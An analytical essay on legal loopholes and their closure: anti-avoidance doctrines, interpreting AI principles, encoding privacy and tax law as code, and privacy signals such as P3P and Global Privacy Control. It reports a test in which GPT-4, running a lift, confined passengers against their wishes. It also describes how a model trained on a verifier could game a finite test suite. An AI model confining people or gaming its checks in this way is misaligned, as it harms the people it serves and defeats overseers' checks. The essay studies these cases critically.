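A legislature worried about loopholes can tell courts to look past an arrangement's form. Tax law has the longest experience with this. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and called the operation a "reorganization", which the law taxed more lightly. Each step fitted the statutory definition, but the US Supreme Court refused to accept the reorganization because the new company never had any business to do. Later that year, however, Britain's highest court let the Duke of Westminster pay his gardener under a deed that made the payments deductible, on the principle that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax.

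Both countries later enacted general rules. A 2010 American law applies when courts test a transaction for economic substance. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Britain's 2013 rule targets arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and officials must consult an independent panel before using it.

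EU law has a broader doctrine called abuse of rights. In a 2000 case, a German company had exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected the EU's export subsidy and sent the starch straight back. The Court of Justice set a two-part test for abuse. The arrangement must defeat the purpose of the rules despite formally complying with them, and the company must have intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

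In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the doctrine to data protection. Someone subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and 13 days later used the GDPR's right of access to ask what data the firm held. The firm refused, calling the request abusive, and the subscriber claimed compensation. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court held that a company may reject even a first request as "excessive" if it proves an "abusive intention", such as manufacturing the grounds for a claim. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence. So can the subscriber's decision to volunteer the data and the short time between subscribing and making the request, according to MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?*.

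An ulterior motive alone does not make a request abusive. In an earlier case, the Court had allowed a patient to demand records to prepare a claim for bad treatment. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would add a rule against abuse to the GDPR, letting companies treat a request as excessive when someone uses these rights for purposes other than protecting personal data. Read literally, that rule could also cover the patient's request.

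The usual objection to such doctrines is that they make the law less certain. A company can follow every word of a law and still not know whether it has complied until a court decides what the company was trying to do. The first part of the EU test does protect a map provider that blurs its customers' positions to reduce its legal duties, because blurring serves the purpose of the rules, a defence the starch exporter did not have. However, MediaLaws notes that under *Brillen Rottler* a court may find abuse based on intention even if the request matches the purpose of the right, which weakens the protection.

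EU law has a general principle prohibiting abuse of rights, so regulators could try to use it against companies as well. If the map provider classed wifi names as "technical data", a regulator would have to show that the provider did so to escape the rule. An email between managers might prove this. If an AI system came up with the classification while maximising revenue, such an email might not exist.

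### Where courts have to hold back

Criminal law limits how far a judge can go to close a loophole. American courts may strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if people can't tell what it forbids. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance on this ground because it banned three or more people from gathering on a pavement and "annoying" passers-by. Under the rule of lenity, a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, although judges usually apply the rule only if serious doubt remains after they have tried other methods of interpretation.

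Both doctrines protect people from punishment they could not have foreseen. They also mean that adding prison sentences doesn't always strengthen a data law, because courts may then read its words more narrowly. An anti-avoidance clause that carried a prison sentence would be especially open to a vagueness challenge.

Courts can also act only when somebody brings a case. The American Civil Liberties Union could not have shown that the NSA had its phone records if Snowden had not leaked an order to Verizon, the ACLU's phone company. People whose data a broker has sold may never find out, and so never sue. Even when a dispute is public, such as the one over Meta's adverts, a final ruling can take more than five years.

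From 1984, US federal courts generally accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Gluck and Bressman's survey showed that drafters sometimes leave a word ambiguous so that an agency can decide what it means. Where older statutes contain such words, courts will now decide their meaning instead.

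The change makes some loopholes harder to close. An agency could adjust its reading as companies adopted new methods, but a court's reading stands until a higher court or Congress changes it. But agencies also reverse themselves when the presidency changes hands, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did over its proposed rule on data brokers. Judges may give companies more stable answers, though these may not be uniform. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the communications regulator's view on whether an online fax service is a "telephone facsimile machine", so judges in different states could disagree about it for years.

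### Interpretive rules for AI systems

Developers who write principles for AI models in ordinary English face the same ambiguity but have no courts to resolve it. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After one passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept the couple in the lift. It later released them, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good. This was a purposive reading of a sort, but the couple had no one to appeal to.

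To measure such ambiguity, the researchers adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. They asked five other language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model's answer differed from the rest in more than half of the conversations. On average, all five models tended to interpret the principles broadly, although most interpreted a principle about avoiding toxicity and racism narrowly.

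The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judgments is "complies" and the rest are "does not comply", the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 when all the judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 judgments, one dissent gives about 0.41 and four give about 0.92.

In one experiment, a model judged each response using 12 different methods of interpretation. One resembled textual interpretation, another resembled purposive interpretation, and the other ten came from narrower canons. A second model then rewrote the five principles that caused the most disagreement. Average entropy fell sharply on 5,000 new conversations, as seen in three of the five principles.

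| Original: the response must… | Revised: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

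Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition. A response that never mentions torture may break the original principle but satisfies the revised one. At least part of the improvement probably came about because the revised principles require less. One rewriting method used a score that rewarded agreement and small edits, so agreement was a proxy for what the principle's author meant.

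When the researchers kept the wording unchanged and told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, whether this helped depended on the principle. Many methods helped with a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about users, but only a few helped with a principle about desiring only humanity's benefit.

Kolt and colleagues suggest several methods that developers could borrow from law. A model could follow canons, reason from past decisions as judges do with precedents, or appeal to broad principles such as fairness. In January 2026 they thought AI systems could not yet do the moral reasoning that the last method requires, but expected them to improve. Kolt also cautions more generally that existing law was not developed with superintelligent AI agents in mind.

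Developers who borrow purposive interpretation from courts also need some of the procedure that courts use with it. A model that judges its own answers is much like a court that hears only the government. Developers could have a second model argue for the opposite reading and have people review a sample of the disputed decisions, which would at least expose a bad reading before training repeats it thousands of times. They also have more freedom than a criminal court to correct behaviour that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, because retraining a model doesn't punish anyone for breaking a rule they could not have understood. But people who rely on the model still need to predict what it will do, and purposive readings make that harder, as they do in law.

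## What happens when data law is written as code

Judges have to interpret data laws partly because legislatures write them in ordinary English. A legislature could instead write a rule in a formal language, where each sentence has a single meaning and a computer can apply the rule. For example, a programmer who encoded the invented location clause would have to choose whether "it" in "keep it secure" refers to the service or the data, which would remove that ambiguity. But the program would still contain the term "secure", and somebody would still have to decide which uses that term covers.

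### Contextual integrity in logic

The best-known formal model of privacy rules builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory treats privacy as a right to appropriate flows of information, where what is appropriate depends on the setting. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-authored, expresses parts of the theory in logic. Compared with access controls and P3P, a format for websites' privacy policies, its rules focus more on whom the information is about, how it is sent, and what happens before and after.

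The model represents each disclosure as a message. A rule can refer to the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the message is about, and to the type of information, called an attribute. Roles can change, as when someone becomes a bank's customer and later stops being one. Attributes form a hierarchy, so a ban on disclosing health information also covers psychotherapy notes, which are a kind of health information.

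*Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) divides the rules into positive norms, which permit a disclosure if a condition holds, and negative norms, which forbid one unless a condition holds. A disclosure must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. Suppose a therapist wants to send session notes to the patient's family doctor. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has a positive norm that permits disclosures for treatment. But a negative norm requires the patient's authorisation for psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as when the therapist who wrote them uses them for treatment. The family doctor didn't write them, so the therapist needs the authorisation.

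Temporal logic adds operators for the order of events. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American financial privacy law, forbids a bank to disclose a customer's details to an unaffiliated company unless the customer first had a chance to opt out. In logic, the bank may disclose only if this is true:

(customer has not opted out) since (bank offered the opt-out).

"A since B" means B happened at some point and A has held from then until now. If the bank offered the opt-out in January and the customer used it in June, the bank could disclose the details in April but not in July.

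Another operator, "eventually", covers duties that fall due later. A hospital may list an unconscious patient in its directory without asking, but must offer the patient a way to opt out when this "becomes practicable". The law sets no date, so a computer can't report a breach until somebody decides that making the offer has become practicable.

### One clause of HIPAA, predicate by predicate

In 2010 Henry DeYoung and colleagues published the first complete encodings of HIPAA's privacy rule and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The encodings cover every clause in the two laws about transmitting information, according to *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011). HIPAA alone has 84 clauses on disclosure. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) later expressed all but one of the encoded clauses in a more restricted logic suited to auditing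 encrypted records. The grammar of these laws is therefore not much of an obstacle to encoding them.

The vocabulary is harder. One HIPAA clause lets a hospital give the police information about a patient who has died, to alert them to the death, if the hospital "has a suspicion that such death may have resulted from criminal conduct". In a simplified encoding, hospital h may send message m about patient p to recipient r if

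covered(h) ∧ police(r) ∧ health_info(m, p) ∧ dead(p) ∧ purpose(m, alert) ∧ suspects_crime(h, p).

The sign ∧ means "and", and each term is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of the things in brackets.

| Predicate | How a computer could check it |
|---|---|
| covered(h) | A register of organisations subject to HIPAA |
| police(r) | A database of roles |
| health_info(m, p) | The contents of the message, or a tag on the file |
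| dead(p) | The hospital's records |
| purpose(m, alert) | **Undefined** |
| suspects_crime(h, p) | **Undefined** |

The encoding names the last two predicates but does not define them. It also leaves undefined "treatment" and the "reasonable belief" that someone is a victim of abuse, which permits other disclosures. Much of what the law permits depends on these terms. Datta and colleagues point out that without the condition about suspicion, a hospital could give the police information about anyone who had died.

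Their auditing program, called reduce, marks each predicate as true, false or unknown based on the hospital's log. If the recipient was an insurer, the program can rule out this clause by itself. If the recipient was a police officer and the patient had died, it reduces the clause to two questions for a human auditor. This saves auditors a lot of work, because they examine only the parts that require judgment.

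It also shows that a loophole can lie in the labels people enter. A hospital employee who wanted to pass a dead celebrity's file to a friend in the police could type "suspected homicide" in the log. The map provider could label an advertising query "service delivery". The program would apply the rule correctly to either false label.

### Purpose as a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, noticed that earlier methods of enforcing purpose rules all assumed that somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose. They proposed a definition that an auditor could use instead, in which an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning how best to achieve that purpose. They developed this definition in a 2012 paper.

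The auditor first models the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every result. A reward r measures how well an action serves one purpose, such as treatment. If σ is a plan that picks an action for every state, its value from state q is

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) V(σ, q′).

This is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. The sum runs over the possible next states q′, t gives their probabilities, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. An action was not for that purpose if no plan with the highest possible value includes it.

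Their main example is a hospital doctor who X-rays a patient and then sends the record to a private practice for a new test. The doctor owns the practice, so the motive could be treatment or profit. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and sending the record delays the diagnosis by one step.

| What the doctor does after the X-ray | Chance of a correct diagnosis | Value for treatment |
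|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses at once | 60% | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Sends the record to the doctor's own practice | 80% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 |
| Sends the record to an outside specialist | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |

The auditor sees in the log that the doctor used the private practice. That choice is worth 7.2 and the best one is worth 8.1, so the auditor concludes the referral was not for treatment. HIPAA also permits disclosures for payment and research, among other purposes, so the auditor repeats the calculation for each. If the referral isn't part of an optimal plan for any permitted purpose, the doctor broke the rule.

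Suppose instead that the doctor made the diagnosis first and sent the record afterwards. Sending it would neither help nor harm the treatment, so a plan that included it would tie for the highest value. Tschantz and colleagues therefore reject redundant actions, those the doctor could leave out and still achieve the goal.

They chose this test over strict necessity because two specialists may be equally good. Neither is then necessary, since the doctor could use the other, but the doctor still needs one of them. The same problem could arise under Maryland's "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. A very literal reading would forbid a company that has two equally good ways of finding a route from using either.

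The method cannot detect a bad motive behind a good choice. If the private practice's test worked 95% of the time, the referral would be worth 8.55 and would be optimal. A doctor who cared only about the fee would then pass the audit, because a devoted doctor would make the same referral. The patient might not mind, but a map provider that needs precise positions for its directions could collect them intending to use them for advertising, and an audit of the collection alone would find nothing wrong. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge further difficulties when someone pursues several purposes at once.

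It can also flag honest people as violators, because it assumes that they plan perfectly. A doctor who mistakenly believed that the private practice succeeded 92% of the time would be flagged. Somebody also has to supply the success rates, which gives the practice a reason to publish a flattering one.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Speed limits ought to be much easier to encode than purposes, since a program only has to compare two numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to try. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science students at the American military academy West Point. They had two weeks to write programs that would find violations and issue mock tickets, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a list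 of speed limits for the route.

The researchers told one group of programmers to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed. The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same hour-long drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) say in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could get over 500 tickets on this trip, although the route has at most two police cars on any day.

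The data was exact, so the differences came from the programmers' decisions. Suppose a car travels 3 mph over the limit for ten minutes while a sensor records its speed every second. If each reading is an offence, the driver gets 600 tickets. If an unbroken stretch of speeding is one offence, the driver gets one. If the program ignores anything less than 5 mph over the limit, as many police officers do, the driver gets none. Speed laws rarely specify which rule to use, because legislators expected an officer to take a single reading with a speed gun.

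Each choice also creates a loophole. A fixed tolerance of 5 mph lets everyone drive 4 mph over the limit all day. If each unbroken stretch of speeding earns one ticket, a driver who never slows down gets only one, while a driver who repeatedly slows to the limit and drifts above it could get ten. The researchers wanted someone with rule-making authority to make these choices and the code to be open to inspection.

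Afterwards, the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, though Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one who would if she could build in a secret exception for herself. That loophole would be in the code, so someone who read only the statute would not find it.

Designers may also change a rule openly. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how baseball's automated system for judging pitches enforces it. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate, but the system checks a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate.

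Hartzog and colleagues conclude that some inefficiency in enforcement is valuable, because legislatures wrote many laws on the assumption that officials would overlook small breaches. In the experiment, for example, hills pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it. They argue that a government that automates the detection of offences should keep people in charge of a later stage, such as reviewing tickets. This argument is persuasive for commuters but less so for data brokers. Regulators detect few violations of data law, and a broker that illegally sold 500 people's records would have little reason to object to 500 penalties.

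### Exceptions, conflicts and gaps in Catala

Programmers can avoid some of these problems if their language is structured like a statute. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed such a language for tax and benefits law, introduced in *Catala* (2021). Statutes usually state a general rule and then its exceptions, and so does a Catala program. If one exception applies, the program uses it, and if two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If no exception applies, the program uses the general rule, or reports an empty result if the general rule doesn't apply either.

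Suppose a law requires a provider to delete journey records after 30 days, or after 90 days if the customer has reported a theft, or after seven days if the customer is under 16.

| Record | Result |
|---|---|
| An adult's journey, no theft | 30 days |
| An adult's journey, theft reported | 90 days |
| A 15-year-old's journey, theft reported | Conflict, because two exceptions apply |
| An adult's search for a restaurant | Empty, because the rule covers only journeys |

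The last two results expose drafting mistakes that a company could exploit, and the legislature could correct them before the law took effect. Heydari and Leowald (2026) report in *Closing the Loop* that Catala has already helped find a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

Formal analysis can also find subtler loopholes. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines the EU's rules on rest for lorry and bus drivers, which software enforces using data from a recorder in the vehicle. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up for it before the end of the third week afterwards. The rules give no earliest date, so on a literal reading, extra rest taken three years before would count. The rules also define a week as Monday to Sunday, although some provisions seem to need it to mean any seven-day period. Programmers therefore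 decide which meaning applies, rather than legislators.

Jespersen and colleagues, some of whom worked on a research project for a company that sells legal software, discuss making the program the official law. The law and the program could then never differ. But any bug would also be law, and a court that wanted to follow the rules' purpose would have less reason to depart from the program's result.

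Even a perfect Catala program would not detect the trick of copying a journey into a new file on day 29, because it would count 30 days from the new file's date, as specified. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same pattern in tax software, where the calculations are reliable and illegal results come mostly from how people translate real events into accounting categories. In data law, people make the same kind of choice when they classify something as a "journey" or "technical data".

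Lawyers also have to check that the code matches the statute. In a small study, French lawyers could follow Catala code after 15 minutes of questions and answers, but many would not certify that it did exactly what the law said. Catala's designers attribute this to unfamiliarity with the American tax provisions in the test, and expect more training to help. That is plausible, but certification matters most if companies or courts are to rely on the code.

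In the master's thesis *Purpose limitation under the GDPR*, Kostadinova asked whether a computer could apply the European test for deciding if a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. Machine-learning programs trained on past examples gave encouraging predictions, but Kostadinova concluded that nobody could fully automate the test because its vague terms require judgment. A prediction might help a company decide whether to ask a lawyer, but it would come without reasons that a customer could challenge.

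### Verified law as a training signal

Translating statutes by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models. In one test that Heydari and Leowald cite, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, which means only that the computer could read it. Wiles asked the older GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into another formal language. Three translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those placed obligations on the wrong people. Newer models would probably do better, but this kind of mistake produces no error message from any model.

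Heydari and Leowald propose to train models to make fewer such mistakes. Their plan borrows from AI systems for mathematics, in which a model generates a proof and a separate program checks it.

1. A language model translates a statute into several candidate programs, written in an extended version of Catala.
2. A small verifier, which contains no language model, checks each program for category mistakes, such as comparing a date with a sum of money. It also looks for conflicts and gaps.
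3. A solver searches for any input that would violate a stated constraint, such as that nobody's tax is ever negative. If none exists, the constraint holds for every input.
4. The program runs on worked examples from legal commentaries.
5. It earns full marks if it passes everything, part marks if it is well formed but fails later checks, and nothing if it is badly formed. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the best ones.

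They call this reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because the verifier never approves a program that fails its checks. But the worked examples in the commentary are a finite test suite, so a model could earn the full reward for a program that handles all of them and misstates the law elsewhere.

Their own example of German deadlines shows that a constraint may guarantee little. If a letter arrives on 10 March and starts a one-month period, the period ends on 10 April, provided that is a working day. One of their constraints is that the deadline must not fall before the event that triggers it. A program that always set the deadline a day early, here 9 April, would satisfy that constraint but make people act sooner than they need to. A program that always set it a day late, here 11 April, would also satisfy the constraint but make people miss their deadlines. The worked examples might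 catch either mistake.

Heydari and Leowald admit that if the program encodes the wrong rule, the verifier "will faithfully verify a wrong conclusion". They would reduce the risk by generating hundreds of thousands of test cases and by printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them paragraph by paragraph. They also argue that ordinary legal chatbots can misread a statute in the same way, and can invent cases and miscalculate as well. The comparison of error rates is fair, but people may check a verified answer less carefully. Hartzog and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

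For questions that need judgment, the proposal is meant to ensure only that an argument is complete and in order. A verifier could confirm that the map provider had considered all five European factors before reusing its customers' journeys for insurance, but not that the provider was right to call the link between directions and premiums "close". The proposal is also untested, since Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared it with other legal AI systems.

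### How much law is settled enough to encode

The usual objection to all this work is that general words have an open texture, meaning that it is unsettled whether they apply to some cases. Heydari and Leowald answer that courts keep reducing this uncertainty. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle banned from a park because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so it must also ban an equally fast motor scooter. It may not ban a child's tricycle, which presents no danger. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next judge is free to decide, and that decision will settle later cases.

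They argue that in a mature legal system, courts have already settled most questions in this way, and that a programmer can encode the answers. This is probably right for everyday questions, since most people who calculate a filing deadline or a child benefit do not need a judge.

Settled law has still proved hard to encode. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an extract from American bankruptcy law and asked each to build a tool that would tell users how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. None of the participants noticed the errors in their own tools. The participants were students working on a short task, and part of the extract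 was deliberately indeterminate, so professional teams might do better. But governments have deployed software with similar faults. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law.

Precedents can also be less settled than they look. In 1992 an American appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel". The same court later treated that decision as settling whether a dredge was a vessel. Heydari and Leowald use this case to illustrate how precedent closes a question. But as they also note, the Supreme Court reversed the dredge decision in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel, so a program that had encoded the appeals court's answer would have been wrong.

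Data law has fewer precedents to encode. California's cases against Sephora, DoorDash and Healthline all ended in settlements, so no court ranked the competing reasons. Even if 99% of the questions about a statute have clear answers, a company with good lawyers that is looking for loopholes will concentrate on the other 1%, or rearrange its business so that a clear answer favours it. The American rule on bulk data has exact thresholds and would be easy to write in Catala, but a correct program would still let a broker sell location data from 900 phones to each of four Chinese companies.

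## Default settings and machine-readable signals

Even a perfectly encoded rule has to specify which uses of data it allows. A default setting needs less detail, because it applies only when nobody makes a choice. If phones withhold their location from every app until the owner agrees, a map provider gets no location data from people who never open the settings, and nobody has to list the uses that this prevents.

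Defaults can have large effects. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees hired before the change, when they had to sign up.

That employer had no reason to talk people out of saving. The law professor Lauren Willis argued in 2013 and 2014 that defaults are much weaker when a company can speak to people directly and profits if they opt out. One of her examples is a 2010 American rule that stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and most debit card payments unless the customer agreed. Banks campaigned to get customers to agree, and those who overdrew most often were the most likely to do so, although they had the most to lose. Willis expected websites to defeat a "don't track"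 default in the same way, by asking users for permission at the right moment and as often as necessary.

### Nonsense codes that passed the filter

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the web's main standards body published in 2002, gave websites a fixed vocabulary for describing how they used data. Its short form, called a compact policy, used codes such as TEL for telemarketing and FIN for financial information. A website sent these codes with a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser.

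Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the codes to determine whether to accept the cookie. By default, it rejected cookies from third parties, meaning companies other than the site the user was visiting, if they came without a compact policy or with one that disclosed certain unwelcome practices. Most people never changed this setting, so an advertising company without an acceptable policy would lose many of its cookies.

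*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, or about 34%. Some errors were typing mistakes, but 98% of the faulty policies still got cookies past Internet Explorer's default settings because the browser looked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether required ones were missing. Amazon's whole policy was AMZN, an invalid code, and Facebook's in 2009 was HONK. The researchers also found 2,756 copies of an invalid policy that Microsoft's support site had recommended as a fix for a technical problem.

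A stricter browser could have rejected an invalid code such as HONK, but it could not have detected a false policy written in valid P3P. One policy, which a blog had recommended because it would get a cookie past any privacy setting, contained no detectable errors and appeared 4,360 times. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of the sites that used it. Only 15 had a human-readable privacy policy, and none of those policies matched the P3P codes.

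A false policy might have counted as deception under American consumer law. When somebody proposed adding a made-up code to disclaim all the others, Cranor (2002), who helped design P3P, replied that the extra code basically meant "just kidding" and that regulators would probably consider it deceptive. But by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission had brought no cases over machine-readable policies. Without enforcement, companies had no reason to make sure that the codes they sent to satisfy the default setting were true.

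### Do Not Track

P3P relied on websites to describe themselves. Do Not Track, which developers began to work on in 2009, had the browser send a signal with each request to say that the user did not want to be tracked. The signal was too simple to garble, but no law obliged anyone to obey it. A 2013 Californian amendment required websites only to disclose how they responded, so a site could lawfully announce that it ignored the signal. The standard also left companies and regulators to define "tracking", according to Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*

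The worst dispute over the Do Not Track signal was about its default setting. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the signal on for everyone in its next browser. Advertisers objected that it would then express Microsoft's preference and not the user's, which was a reasonable objection because the signal was supposed to report a choice. But users who had made no choice had not asked for tracking either, and because no law said how to treat them, websites could choose the more profitable interpretation. Browser makers have since been removing the setting.

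### A signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which researchers, browser makers and publishers proposed in 2020, is technically even simpler. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. A website must treat any other value as if the line were missing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining GPC*), so users can use the signal to refuse but not to consent.

Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control (GPC) has legal force. Since January 2021, California has required businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as an opt-out from selling and sharing personal data, both of which the law defines broadly. Several other states have followed. Sephora's 2022 settlement with California was partly about ignoring GPC. The signal does not stop a company from profiling people on its own site.

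Researchers usually measure compliance by checking whether a website records the opt-out in the standard codes that advertising companies use. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, examined 11,708 sites. Among those that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of these codes, 44% recorded the opt-out correctly in every code they used in December 2023, and 45% in April 2024. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 sites from Californian internet addresses in late 2025. About 47% of the sites that used the industry's newest code set it to "opted out" when GPC was on, compared with 15% in the earlier study. The samples differ, but a rise that large probably reflects some real improvement.

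Recording an opt-out is only part of obeying it. Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that send a record of the visit to another company. They tried three ways of opting out, including GPC. Depending on the method, 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels altogether and another 57–64% loaded fewer. The remaining 29–38% loaded as many as before, or more.

The opt-out can also fail to pass from one company to another. In the same study, 82.7% of advertisers never received either of the industry's codes. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the browser also attaches GPC to the requests it sends to advertisers, so some could learn of the opt-out directly. But when a website sends data from its own server to an advertiser's server, the browser is not involved, and the advertiser will not know about the opt-out unless the website passes it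 on.

None of these measurements proves that a particular company broke the law. A pixel may belong to a service provider, which may lawfully receive data under a contract that researchers can't see. In a March 2026 audit, webXray, a company that checks websites for privacy violations, concluded that Google ignored GPC in 86% of cases across 7,634 sites. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray markets its product to litigators. Google says in its documentation that it responds to the signal by showing only non-personalised adverts. If so, lawyers would still have to argue over whether "sell" and "share" cover a Google cookie that appears after an opt-out.

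### Asking people to change their minds

Companies have also done what Willis predicted. In December 2024 Facebook showed users with GPC a banner saying that the signal had changed an advertising setting and that they could turn the setting back on. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to confirm that they have honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners give this confirmation as confusingly as possible, and wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

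On 4 December 2026, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed regulations that would name GPC expressly and require businesses to honour it before they load tracking technology for selling or sharing data. The regulations would also clarify how the signal applies to pseudonymous profiles and to cookie syncing, in which advertising companies match their separate codes for the same browser. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

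A separate law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Microsoft began adding the setting to Edge in October 2026, according to Marteklas's *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (2026). Apple's first test version for Safari put it under "Advanced", away from the browser's other privacy settings, a choice Heer criticises in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (2026). In *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), The Markup expected the Act to help people nationwide. That now looks less certain because Google will probably show Chrome's setting only where the law requires it, according to Cubbins's *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly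 only show up where required* (2026).

The Act does not change the default. Californians who do nothing will still send no opt-out signal, and businesses may still sell their data, unless they have chosen a browser such as Brave or DuckDuckGo that turns the signal on for them. The Act does make opting out easier. If opting out took a minute per website, someone who used 300 websites would need five hours, while turning on one browser setting takes about a minute. In one small survey, 46 of 49 people said they would turn the setting on, but people often don't do what they tell researchers they would.

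### Apple's prompt

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced for iPhones in April 2021, changes the default by requiring apps to ask permission before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Until the person agrees, the app receives a row of zeros instead of the phone's advertising identifier, a code that apps had used to recognise the phone. Zimmeck and colleagues note that the duty to ask comes from developers' contracts with Apple, not from a statute. Apple can enforce it by removing an app from its store.

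Most people refused tracking. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry reported that about 4% of daily American users had allowed it. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, counted only people who had seen a prompt and found much higher rates, though still below half. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. Meta was campaigning against the prompt and so had some reason to exaggerate, but its estimate is more than 20 times the €390 million Ireland fined it over the legal ground for its adverts.

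Companies still found ways to track people. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. Apple's block on the identifier worked, but on average the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. Many also collected details such as the phone's model and settings, which a company can combine into a "fingerprint" that identifies the device. Apple's rules forbid fingerprinting, yet the researchers found apps that obtained a shared fingerprint-based identifier from a server. Apple could block its own identifier in software, but to enforce the fingerprinting ban it had to catch the developers who broke it.

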